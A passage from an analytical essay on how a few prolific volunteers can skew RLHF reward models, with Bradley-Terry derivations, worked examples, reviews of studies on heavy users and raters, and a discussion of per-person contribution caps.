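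p × log σ(d) + (1 − p) × log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this expression with respect to d is p − σ(d). Training therefore raises d while the predicted chance is below p, lowers it while the chance is above p, and settles where the two are equal. Solving σ(d) = p gives

d = log(p / (1 − p))

The reward gap is thus the log-odds of the rate at which the ratings favour the long answer. Suppose person i supplies a share sᵢ of the ratings and chooses the long answer with probability pᵢ. Apart from chance variation,

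p = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

Each person's preference counts in proportion to how many ratings they gave, whereas an average over people would weight each of the n people by 1/n.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that if the data compare all pairs of many answers equally often, the learned scores rank the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its chance of beating another answer, averaged over the other answers and over raters. The rater's identity is an example of what they call "hidden context", which is anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model.

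Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of the customers who rate it come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Even if the customers were evenly mixed, a few people from high-income families who submit many ratings could produce the same result.

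Theoretical work on pooled training usually assumes that people contribute equally. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result of such training as the preferences of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices. For simplicity, they assume that each user supplies the same number of comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, assume that each comparison comes from a rater drawn at random. Neither assumption fits a volunteer project, where some people rate more than others and the mythical user resembles those who rated most.

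### Ten volunteers out of a thousand

Consider a project with 1,000 volunteers and 100,000 ratings.

| | People | Ratings | Ratings per person | How often they choose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy contributors | 10 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 990 | 40,000 | about 40 | 40% |

If 10 of 1,000 volunteers supply 60% of the ratings and choose the longer answer 80% of the time, while the other 990 choose it 40% of the time, the longer answer is chosen in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% of all ratings. This gives a reward gap of log(0.64/0.36) = +0.58 in favor of longer answers. Weighting each volunteer equally would lower the rate to (10 × 0.8 + 990 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 40.4% and the gap to −0.39. The reward model therefore scores longer answers higher, although 99% of the volunteers usually choose the shorter one.

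For two groups, the difference between the pooled rate and the average person's rate is

(heavy contributors' share of ratings − their share of people) × (difference in taste)

Here that is (0.60 − 0.01) × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.236, or 23.6 percentage points. This product is zero if the two groups agree or if everyone contributes equally, so neither extreme concentration nor a large disagreement does harm on its own.

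Concentration also makes the result depend more on chance. Suppose heavy contributors are no different from other people on average, but individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. The pooled rate then has a standard deviation of 20 divided by the square root of the effective number of contributors. That number is about 28 in this project, so the pooled rate would typically differ from the average person's by 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 if all 1,000 people contributed equally. An error of 23.6 points is far too large to be chance, so it would occur only if the ten people shared a taste.

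### How many ratings it takes

Suppose other volunteers have given N ratings and choose the longer answer at a rate p below 50%. A newcomer chooses it at a rate q above 50%. The number of ratings the newcomer needs to bring the pooled rate to exactly 50%, where the reward gap is zero, is

m = N × (0.5 − p) / (q − 0.5)

The table applies this to the 40,000 ratings from the less active volunteers.

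| How often the others choose the longer answer | Ratings needed from someone who chooses it 80% of the time | Ratings needed from someone who always chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 13,333 | 8,000 |
| 45% | 6,667 | 4,000 |
| 49% | 1,333 | 800 |

The number of ratings one person needs to influence a reward model doubles if everyone else gives twice as many, and it shrinks as the others approach an even split. Someone who gives 2% of the ratings, all for the same side, can tip a question on which the others divide 49 to 51.

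In the running example, leaving out one of the ten heavy contributors lowers the reward gap from 0.575 to 0.531. Leaving out one of the other 990 changes it by about 0.0004, roughly a hundredth as much. The longer answer gets the higher reward until eight of the ten heavy contributors are left out.

The figures also depend on what counts as a rating, because a single task can produce several comparisons. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) uses two preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, people score each response, so every pair can become a comparison, and four responses yield six pairs. In Community Alignment, people only pick a favourite from four, which yields three pairs because the other responses are not ranked against each other. Unless training divides each task's weight among its pairs, people who do the more detailed tasks gain extra influence.

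Heavy contributors can also gain influence by exaggerating. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the ten volunteers chose the longer answer every time instead of 80% of the time, the pooled rate would rise from 64% to 76% and the reward gap would double, to 1.15. The same exaggeration by ten ordinary volunteers, who gave about 400 ratings between them, would raise the pooled rate by a quarter of a percentage point.

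### Optimisation enlarges the gap

A reward gap of 0.58 looks modest, but the reinforcement-learning stage magnifies it. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution for a language model trained on the scores minus the penalty for drifting. Its probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(score / τ)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. For two answers that start with equal probability, the final odds are e^(d/τ). Substituting d = log(p / (1 − p)) gives

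odds = (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ)

With τ = 0.1, training raises the odds among the ratings to the tenth power, so the pooled odds of 0.64 to 0.36 (1.78 to 1) in favour of the longer answer become 315 to 1. The same calculation on the average person's preference gives 49 to 1 in favour of the shorter answer.

| Penalty τ | Longer answers if the reward model fits the pooled rate | Longer answers if it fits the average person's rate |
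|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 31.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 2.0% |

With a penalty of 1, the trained model would give long answers exactly as often as the ratings favoured them. With weaker penalties, it would almost always give the kind of answer most ratings favoured.

Real penalties can be even weaker. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a coefficient of 0.02 for InstructGPT, with values between 0.01 and 0.02 working best. At 0.02, the formula gives odds of over a trillion to one. Nobody should expect such odds in practice, because the formula describes the best possible solution and developers usually stop training long before reaching it.

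### What the calculation assumes

The derivation assumes that the reward model can match the observed rate exactly. Many methods penalize large scores, which shrinks every gap between scores but doesn't change which answer scores higher in a two-answer comparison. The 315-to-1 result also assumes equal starting odds. If the starting model gave the shorter answer ten times as often as the longer one, the final odds would be about 32 to 1.

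Everyone in the example judges the same pair, but the result also holds for thousands of different pairs if length is the only feature the reward model can use and both groups see similar pairs. In real data, longer answers may also be more accurate or more repetitive, and the reward model has to separate these effects. A heavy contributor who likes detail could then raise the scores of detailed answers without raising those of padded ones.

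The formula also averages how often people choose an answer, which is different from averaging how much they like it. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of reader. One type strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value to readers, but pooled training ranks medium ones first because they win slightly more of their comparisons. Collecting the same number of ratings from each person would not fix this. Gölz and colleagues prove that standard training can fall far short of the best achievable average satisfaction even when contributions are equal.

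### Influence through prompts, answers and single ratings

A volunteer who rarely judges answers may still affect the reward model by writing prompts. Suppose everyone has the same taste and prefers the longer answer 70% of the time for programming questions but 40% of the time for casual chat. If a fifth of the prompts are about programming, the longer answer is preferred 46% of the time overall. If a few prolific programmers write enough prompts to raise that share to four fifths, the rate becomes 64%, the same as in the running example, although nobody's taste is unusual.

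A reward model can correct for this kind of influence more easily than for a rater's taste. Because the prompt is one of its inputs, a sufficiently flexible model can learn to reward length in programming answers and brevity in chat. It cannot learn that a taste for long answers belongs to ten people, because its inputs do not include the rater's identity.

Writing the candidate answers has a less obvious effect. Shirali and colleagues describe a case in which two equally common types of people disagree about answers 1 and 2, and a third answer rarely appears in the comparisons. Raising the third answer's frequency from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the first two, even with unlimited data. This happens because pooled training ranks answers by their average chance of winning, and answer 1 does better against the third answer than answer 2 does. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves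 more generally that whenever no single set of scores can reproduce people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model changes with the answers in the dataset.

Procaccia and colleagues study a special case, in which someone adds near-copies of an existing answer. Standard training doesn't guarantee that scores will stay stable after this. In their experiment, with language models as raters, the near-copies changed the standard method's scores significantly more than those of a method that gives similar answers less weight. On OpenAssistant, where volunteers wrote the answers, a prolific writer with a fixed style could have had this effect without ranking any answers.

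Being the only person to rate a category can matter more than having a large share of the whole dataset. If the ten heavy contributors were the only people to rate poetry, the rate for poetry would be 80% and the reward gap 1.39, whatever the other 990 chose elsewhere. With a penalty of 0.1, the final odds would be about a million to one. A volunteer who gave 200 of the 100,000 ratings supplied only 0.2% of the total, but those 200 could be all the ratings in Esperanto. Their effect on Esperanto rewards would then depend on how much the reward model carries over from other languages.

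Research datasets often have only one rater per prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces the Community Alignment dataset, reports this for PRISM and for HH, an early Anthropic dataset. Community Alignment has at least ten raters for 2,582 of its prompts.

### When heavy contributors matter less

Requiring several raters per item limits any one person's influence. If a single volunteer, rather than ten, had supplied 60% of the ratings in the running example, requiring five different people to judge each pair would cap that volunteer's share at 20% and lower the pooled rate from 64% to 48%. The rule does little against a like-minded group, because ten heavy contributors could still fill three of the five places on an average pair, leaving the rate at 64%. Even with 20 raters per pair, they could fill half the places, and the rate would be 60%.

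A reward model is better protected when heavy contributors and other raters have similar preferences. If the heavy contributors chose the longer answer 45% of the time, the pooled rate would be 43%, and the reward model would still favour shorter answers. Such agreement is more likely on questions of fact than on matters of style.

A reward model also can't learn a preference that depends on information missing from its inputs. For example, some volunteers may tend to pick whichever answer appears on the left. The model's inputs don't include position, so if the site shuffles the answers, these choices look random. They still weaken the signal from everyone else's ratings. If the ten heavy contributors always chose the left-hand answer, they would pick the longer one half the time, and the pooled rate would be 46%. The reward gap would shrink from the −0.41 that the other 990 contributors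 would produce alone to −0.16. After optimisation with a penalty of 0.1, the shorter answer's lead would be 5 to 1 instead of 58 to 1. The same would happen if five of the ten preferred long answers and the other five preferred short ones just as strongly.

### Language models can learn the habits of individual writers

The best-known experiments on dominant contributors predate modern reward models. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets for testing language understanding, all with examples written by paid workers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions. For MNLI, workers wrote sentences that followed from a given statement, contradicted it or did neither. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to give the correct answers.

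| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5,457 | 11,096 | 402,517 |
| Writers | 84 | 132 | 380 |
| Share written by the most productive person | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Accuracy without the writer's identifier | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the writer's identifier | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change in accuracy on less active, unseen writers, in points | −23 to −12 | −10 to +7 | −5 to +3 |

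Adding an identifier for the writer raised accuracy on all three datasets, though the improvement on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance. BERT could also often identify an example's writer from the text alone. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for the top writers in MNLI, which was larger and less concentrated.

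For the last row of the table, Geva and colleagues kept all the work of a group of five less active writers out of BERT's training data, then tested the model on it. They did this for five such groups on OpenBookQA, and each time accuracy was lower than with a random split of the same size. The exact figures are uncertain because the groups were small. The one with the largest drop had written only about 44 questions.

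Geva and colleagues also left the most productive writers out of training one at a time. Accuracy on the missing person's examples fell in only about half the cases, partly because some people write easier questions than others. To separate difficulty from familiarity, they moved 10% to 30% of the person's examples back into training, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on the person's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points for all the top writers in the two question datasets. BERT's earlier errors were evidently due partly to unfamiliarity with how these people wrote, and not only to the difficulty of their questions.

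These results concern people who write text, so they apply most directly to projects like OpenAssistant. A click on one of two answers carries no writing style for a reward model to recognise. But on Chatbot Arena the voter usually also writes the prompt, so a reward model might learn to associate a prompt's style with particular preferences. That could limit a heavy voter's influence to similar prompts, but it could also make the reward model look more accurate than it is if the same people appear in the test set.

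Models learn a person's habits more easily when that person contributes a lot. Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024), in *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, compared about 3,000 samples from seven datasets of labelled text, most of them about offensive language or emotions. The number of labels per person mattered most to how well a model could predict individuals' labels. Unlike a pooled reward model, those models received the person's identity.

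### Reward models stay decisive where people disagree

If raters split evenly on a pair, the formula gives a reward gap of zero, but real reward models often favour one answer anyway. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets whose published versions had merged them. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Raters had diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The count excludes pairs on which raters expressed only ties or slight preferences.

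Zhang and colleagues then looked for the causes of disagreement in samples of these pairs. Differences in length and detail contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, more than any other cause. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%, respectively. Length is therefore a realistic choice for the running example, and most of the disagreement reflects taste rather than carelessness.

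Researchers trained reward models on preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, and compared the models' scores on 500 new pairs of answers. When raters agreed on the better answer, a model trained on averaged HelpSteer2 ratings gave its preferred answer an average lead of 1.57 points. The lead was still 1.22 points when raters disagreed, and 1.34 when some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other.

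Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap between two answers could identify the pairs that strongly divided people. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every individual judgement instead of the majority verdict didn't help. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer scored between 0.58 and 0.62, and it predicted which answer people preferred about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did.

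The formula assumes many ratings of the same pair, but these reward models had to generalise from a handful of ratings on each of many pairs, which probably explains why they were more decisive than the formula implies. In a concentrated dataset, a pair that would divide the public may therefore get a confident score in whichever direction the busiest raters leaned, and the developer could not detect this from the score alone. Zhang and colleagues did not test this effect directly, since they did not separate heavy from occasional raters.

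### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to retrain a reward model without the ratings from its heaviest contributors and compare its scores with the original's. No published study appears to have done this.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment with InstructGPT's paid raters. OpenAI divided the raters into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, then trained five reward models, each on four groups, and tested each model on the group left out. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters whose data the model had trained on and 69.6% for the others. (The paper's appendix swaps these labels, apparently by mistake.) The 2.8-point drop suggests that no group had very unusual tastes. But OpenAI chose these raters partly because they agreed with its researchers on test comparisons, so they were probably more alike than volunteers would be.

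In a more varied group, pooled models are also rather poor at predicting the choices of people they weren't trained on. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on 1,113 PRISM participants from many countries, and the model predicted 64% of the choices made by 278 others. The experiment didn't vary how many ratings each person supplied, so the result can't be attributed to concentration.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) filtered raters by consistency rather than by how many ratings they gave. In a set of harmfulness ratings, removing the less consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, because the more consistent raters tended to see more harm. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would change a reward model trained on the ratings.

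Methods that need less computation could estimate a person's influence without a full retraining. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how each rating affects a reward model's errors on a set of trusted judgements. Adding up the estimates for one person's ratings would give a rough measure of their total influence, but the paper's experiment on raters used simulated people. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates how much each of nine data sources contributes to a trained model, but not how much individual raters contribute.

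The 2023 Chatbot Arena release includes user codes, which would allow the full experiment. A researcher could train one reward model on all 33,000 conversations, another without those of the 115 busiest users, and several more after removing a random fifth of the conversations. The random removals are needed because any reward model changes when it loses a fifth of its data. If removing the busiest users changed the scores no more than the random removals did, their influence on this dataset would be small. The test ratings should come only from people who appear in none of the training sets, and each person should count equally.

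## Whether heavy contributors want something different

In the running example, the heavy contributors distorted the result only because they liked longer answers more than other people did. No volunteer project has published figures on whether its heavy and light contributors differ in this way, so the evidence has to come from related studies of how active users rank chatbots, what they ask for, and how experienced people rate items ranging from beer to pictures of galaxies.

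### The personal rankings of 115 Arena users

Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the 20 models in the 2023 Chatbot Arena release separately for each of 115 active users, who together cast about a fifth of the votes. They compared each user's ranking with the overall one, leaving out any model the user had never judged. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

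Gârbacea and colleagues used two scoring methods. Under Elo, every model starts with 1,000 points, and the winner of each vote takes points from the loser, taking more if the result is a surprise. The average correlation under Elo was 0.43, with individual users ranging from −0.32 to 0.90. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all of a person's votes at once, the average correlation was only 0.04, and 66 of the 115 users were below 0.1. The researchers conclude that a single leaderboard misleads most people who use it to choose a model.

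A few dozen votes per person are too few to support that conclusion. Each vote involves two models, so someone with 59 votes, roughly the average, has judged each of the 20 models about six times. Someone with 25 votes has judged each one two or three times. Suppose all 115 users had exactly the same taste, and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 Elo points, or 0.58 on the Bradley–Terry scale. The random error in a model's personal score would be roughly

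1 / √(number of comparisons × average p(1 − p))

With six comparisons and an average p(1 − p) of 0.22, the error is 0.87, which is larger than the true differences between models. The expected correlation between a personal ranking and the true one is then about

0.58 / √(0.58² + 0.87²) = 0.55

For someone with 25 votes it is about 0.40. The observed 0.43 lies between these values, so people with identical tastes could have produced it. If the true spread were 150 points, such people would average between 0.5 and 0.7, and some of the shortfall would reflect real differences in taste.

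Much of the noise comes from people disagreeing with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged some pairs of chatbot answers twice. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 such comparisons, the rate one would expect if people chose their usual preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Agreement was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight.

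The Bradley–Terry result is harder to explain, because it comes from the same votes as the Elo result. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, while Elo smooths people's rankings toward the overall one. But a personal Elo score uses only that person's votes, so it can't move toward the overall ranking unless those votes support it. A more likely explanation is that Bradley–Terry scores are unreliable with so little data. If a model has won all its comparisons, a higher score always fits the votes better, so there is no best value. Among evenly matched models that a user has judged only twice, about half will have won both times or lost both.

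Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict each user's scores from the topics and style of their prompts. They trained on 97 users and tested on 18. The error was 35% lower for Elo and 12% lower for Bradley–Terry than if they had predicted the average scores for everyone. This suggests that some of the differences between users are real, but the researchers chose their model designs based on how well they performed on the same 18 users, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

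Even real differences among the 115 wouldn't show that heavy users differ as a group. If some prefer long answers and others short ones, their votes largely cancel out in pooled training. The study has no light users to compare them with, because people with fewer than 25 comparisons were too inactive to have their own rankings. A researcher could instead fit one ranking to the 115 users' combined votes and another to everyone else's. They could also split each active user's votes in half at random and check whether the two halves agree with each other more than with the crowd. The public file has the data needed for both tests.

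### Active users ask for different things

Chat logs give better evidence that heavy and light users differ. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, and grouped them by how many days they had used it. To get enough heavy users, they sampled about 250 people for each number of days from 1 to 49, and another 250 with 50 or more. A language model sorted the conversations into 30 topics.

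Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their conversations. The table shows the differences between light and heavy users, in percentage points, for some of the topics. Light users were active on 1 to 10 days and heavy users on at least 26.

| Topic | Copilot: light users | Copilot: difference for heavy users | WildChat: light users | WildChat: difference for heavy users |
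|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | +3.8 | 14.5% | −1.4 |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | +2.9 | 21.6% | −6.7 |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | +1.5 | 4.7% | +1.1 |
| Professional writing | 1.0% | +1.4 | 1.0% | +1.7 |
| Machine learning and AI | 1.4% | +0.1 | 3.4% | −0.4 |
| Travel | 3.2% | −2.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Home and car | 4.9% | −2.3 | 1.2% | +0.7 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | −3.9 | 2.9% | 0.0 |

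On Copilot, heavy users asked for more help with programming and writing, and less with travel, home repairs and gadgets. On WildChat, programming and creative writing were less common among heavy users than light ones.

The main reason for the disagreement is probably that WildChat attracted unusual people from the start. Its chatbots were on Hugging Face, where many visitors work with AI, and even its light users asked about programming more often than Copilot's heavy users did. Like Chatbot Arena, WildChat identifies people by network address, so one heavy user can appear as several light ones. It also has few long-term users. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found that only 837 of 2.6 million users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

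Hicke and Tomlinson dropped every address with more than 161 conversations to exclude shared networks, which may also have removed some of WildChat's heaviest users. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, kept prolific users in an earlier WildChat release and found a very different pattern. Requests for fiction made up 34% of the English conversations, but only 7.1% when the researchers counted one conversation per user. Among people who asked for fiction, 2% started more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Some requested versions of the same story for months.

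Which website people use seems to matter more than how heavily they use it. Creative writing was 2.9 points more common among Copilot's heavy users than among its light users, but 18.1 points more common among WildChat's light users than among Copilot's light users. The same may be true of enthusiasm for AI. Copilot's heavy users talked about AI barely more often than its light users, while WildChat's light users talked about it more than twice as often. A volunteer project that recruits through AI forums could therefore have unusual raters even if they all contribute equally.

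People who become heavy users also seem to differ from the beginning. Copilot's heavy users already wrote more complex messages and pursued different kinds of task in their early conversations. The differences between activity groups were about ten times larger than the changes in a typical user over time. If this also holds for volunteers who rate answers, the busiest ones already differed from the rest when they joined, and practice explains little of the difference.

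These studies measure what people ask for, not which answers they prefer. The chat logs make it plausible that heavy and light users have different preferences, but a heavy user and a light user who ask the same programming question may still choose the same answer. The distinction matters because a skewed mix of topics is easier to correct for in a reward model than skewed preferences.

### Does practice make people better raters?

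If heavy contributors judge differently because they judge better, a project might welcome their influence. They have had more practice and more time to learn the guidelines. Citizen science projects can test whether heavy contributors are more accurate because researchers have reliable answers for at least some of the images.

Experienced volunteers mostly did better, though not by much. In *Galaxy Zoo* (2022), volunteers marked bright clumps in galaxies, and their estimated skill rose steadily as they marked more images. Part of this rise may come from the method, because each person's estimate starts at a default value and moves away from it only as evidence accumulates. The volunteers who stayed may also have been better from the start.

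Brenskelle, Guralnick and colleagues asked online volunteers whether pressed plants had leaves, flowers or fruit (*Maximizing human effort for analyzing scientific images*, 2020). Only 50 of the 392 volunteers labelled at least 30 images, and within this group those who labelled more were more accurate. But individual differences mattered more than practice. The type of plant, the feature and the number of images labelled together explained 8% of the variation in accuracy, and adding differences between volunteers raised this to 27%. In a separate test with 18 in-person participants, botanical experience made little difference.

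Practice may not help at all without feedback. *Infection Inspection* asked volunteers to judge from images whether bacteria were resistant to an antibiotic. In a trial run, their accuracy didn't improve with the number of images they classified, so the researchers added feedback. People who compare chatbot answers normally get no such feedback, and nobody could provide it on matters of taste.

Less committed volunteers can also be useful. On a project to count marine iguanas in drone photographs, ten people made 18% of the 1.4 million classifications. *Citizen scientists reliably count endangered Galápagos marine iguanas from drone images* reports a test that left out everyone who hadn't logged in, a group who each made about half as many classifications as registered volunteers. Without their votes, accuracy on photographs that contained iguanas fell by 9% in the first phase and 2% in the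 second, and stayed the same in the third. Having fewer votes per photograph may explain the drop, but the anonymous votes were clearly not making the results worse.

Even experts who have made thousands of judgements disagree about borderline cases. In *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026), 769 volunteers graded images of possible gravitational lenses (galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them) as definite, probable, possible or not a lens. About 50 researchers had graded the same candidates, each making between 4 and 8,032 judgements. One researcher's grade was worth about 1.9 volunteers' grades. But some researchers were much more optimistic than others, and both the researchers and the volunteers disagreed a lot about the intermediate grades.

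Holloway and colleagues had no better standard, so they defined the correct grade as the researchers' consensus. That is reasonable for lenses, because later measurements can show whether the consensus was right. If a preference project measured skill the same way, a volunteer who liked shorter answers than the staff did would count as a poor rater, and no later measurement could correct the mistake.

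### Equal care, different judgements

The closest thing to a direct comparison of heavy and light raters comes from paid work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) found that the busiest 5.7% of workers did 42.2% of the tasks they examined. They gave the same survey to about 250 workers who met the usual requirements (more than 100 completed tasks and an approval rating of at least 95%) and to about 250 newcomers with fewer than 50 tasks. Most of the first group were probably very experienced, since 63% of a third sample, which was open to anyone, had completed at least 5,000 tasks.

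| | Usual workers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all four attention checks | 81.2% | 78.6% |
| Average time taken | 12.7 minutes | 17.8 minutes |
| Trick puzzles solved, out of three | 2.01 | 1.28 |
| Had seen the puzzles before | 75.0% | 27.6% |
| Would divert a runaway trolley to kill one person and save five | 74.0% | 92.2% |
| Would push someone in front of it to save five | 25.6% | 18.7% |
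| Democrats | 48.2% | 30.6% |
| Christians | 38.4% | 53.8% |

The two groups paid about equal attention. The experienced workers did better on the puzzles, which have right answers, and many had seen those puzzles before. On the first trolley question, which has no agreed answer, the groups differed by 18 percentage points. Robinson and colleagues can't tell whether this was because the experienced workers had seen the dilemma so often or because they already differed from the other group, as their politics and religion suggest. A check for careless work would have missed the difference.

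An 18-point gap would matter in a preference dataset. If the 115 active Arena users differed this much from everyone else on answer length, they would move the pooled rate by 3.6 points. In the more concentrated running example, the same gap would move it by almost 11 points.

A later study, *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, had much less positive results for ordinary workers. It tested more than 1,300 participants in 2024. Workers with "master" status, which Amazon gives to those with a strong record, produced excellent data, but other workers produced poor data, even those with approval ratings of 95% or more. This favours experienced raters, but Amazon chooses masters for the quality of their work, so the result doesn't show the effect of practice alone.

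The best evidence on how taste changes with experience comes from product reviews. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) analysed 15 million reviews of beer, wine, food and films. For people with at least 50 ratings, the model divided each reviewer's history into up to five stages, so that people at the same stage rated things alike. Reviewers could stay at a stage or move forward, but never go back. McAuley and Leskovec called people in the last stage experts and those in the first stage beginners.

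Experts' and beginners' ratings of the same beers differed by up to half a star out of five. Experts gave higher ratings than beginners to almost all strong ales, which are bitter, and lower ratings to almost all lagers. Experts also agreed more with one another, and their ratings were usually the easiest to predict. A project that selected raters for consistency and agreement would therefore choose the experts, and its data would reflect their taste for bitter beer.

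Experts and beginners differed mostly in degree. Hardly any products were popular with one group and unpopular with the other, but experts liked the popular ones more and disliked the unpopular ones more. If chatbot raters develop in the same way, heavy contributors would widen the gaps between scores more often than they reversed the order. The comparison isn't exact, because writing many reviews didn't always make someone an expert. Some people wrote about as many reviews at each stage as those who became experts, but more slowly, and never reached the last stage.

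Fatigue could also change what heavy contributors prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that prolonged strain may affect which answers raters reward. The effects would average out over many ratings if strain pushed each person in a random direction, but not if it pushed most people the same way, for example towards warmer answers. The paper presents this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and reports no measured effect. Most of the public evidence of strain concerns paid workers who review harmful material. Volunteers can stop when they are tired, although someone defending a place on a leaderboard may carry on.

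### Having both groups judge the same pairs

To settle whether heavy contributors want something different, a project would need heavy and light contributors to judge the same pairs of answers. Ordinary Chatbot Arena votes don't allow a fair comparison because visitors type their own prompts. If heavy users chose longer answers more often, that could be because they ask more programming questions.

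A voting site could instead start by showing every new visitor a few pairs drawn at random from a common set. Some months later, the operators could compare the choices on those pairs between people who became heavy contributors and people who never returned. Any difference would show that the people who stayed had different tastes from the start. The operators could then give the heavy contributors more pairs from the same set to see whether practice, habit or fatigue had changed their choices.

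Some pairs should contain a factual error that raters can check, and others should differ mainly in length, tone or layout. Heavy contributors might catch more errors and otherwise choose like everyone else, in which case their large share of the ratings would improve the reward model. Or they might catch no more errors than others but choose the longer answer far more often, as in the running example.

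Such a study would gain more from adding people than from collecting more votes from each person. Suppose 115 heavy contributors judge 20 pairs each and 1,000 light contributors judge two each, and individuals' rates of choosing the longer answer have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 4.7 points. Doubling the number of pairs per heavy contributor would reduce it only to 4.5, while doubling the number of heavy contributors would reduce it to 3.7.

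OpenAssistant may already have suitable data, because three volunteers ranked each set of replies. If its records of who ranked what still exist, its organisers could compare how often heavy and light contributors put the longer reply first in the sets that both groups ranked.

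## Limiting how much each person contributes

A project can reduce the influence of its heavy contributors without knowing whether their preferences differ from those of other contributors. It can set a contribution cap, which limits how many ratings from each person it collects or uses in training. The main alternative is to keep every rating but weight it according to who gave it.

### Limits during collection and afterwards

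A website can limit how much volunteers rate while they are working. A rate limit stops someone from submitting many ratings within a few minutes, a daily quota makes them wait until the next day, and a lifetime limit, like the one on Pick-a-Pic, stops them permanently. Rate limits and daily quotas do little to reduce concentration because they restrict speed rather than totals. Someone who fills a quota of 20 every day reaches 6,000 ratings in ten months, and on Zooniverse the volunteers who contributed most were mainly those who kept coming back.

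Paid projects can assign work directly. *Cheems* (2025), a paper on building Chinese reward models, used 29 professional annotators, who each made about 40 three-way comparisons per working day. Its software assigned prompts according to expertise and past performance. If everyone worked similar hours, each person supplied about 3.4% of the data. Volunteers keep no fixed hours, so a volunteer site can only offer scarce tasks to its less active members first, and they may decline.

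Developers can also accept every rating but use at most K per person when they train the reward model. Some of the volunteers' work then goes unused, but the developers can compare several values of K and change the cap later. They need to know who gave each rating, and they must apply the cap before merging people's judgements. They also need to decide whether to count tasks or comparisons. If a single task yields six comparisons, as in PRISM, a cap of 400 comparisons allows only about 67 tasks.

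### What a cap does to the running example

If person i gave nᵢ ratings, a cap leaves the smaller of nᵢ and K. A group's share of the remaining data is

(sum of min(nᵢ, K) over the group) / (sum of min(nᵢ, K) over everyone)

In the running example, ten people gave 6,000 ratings each and 990 people gave about 40 each. A cap of 400 ratings per person leaves 4,000 ratings from the ten and all 40,000 from the others. This reduces the ten's share from 60% to 9%, but it discards 56% of the project's ratings.

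| Cap | Share from the ten heaviest | Ratings discarded | Longer answer chosen | Reward gap | Effective number of contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0% | 64% | +0.58 | 28 |
| 3,000 | 43% | 30% | 57% | +0.29 | 53 |
| 1,333 | 25% | 47% | 50% | 0 | 147 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 50% | 48% | −0.08 | 215 |
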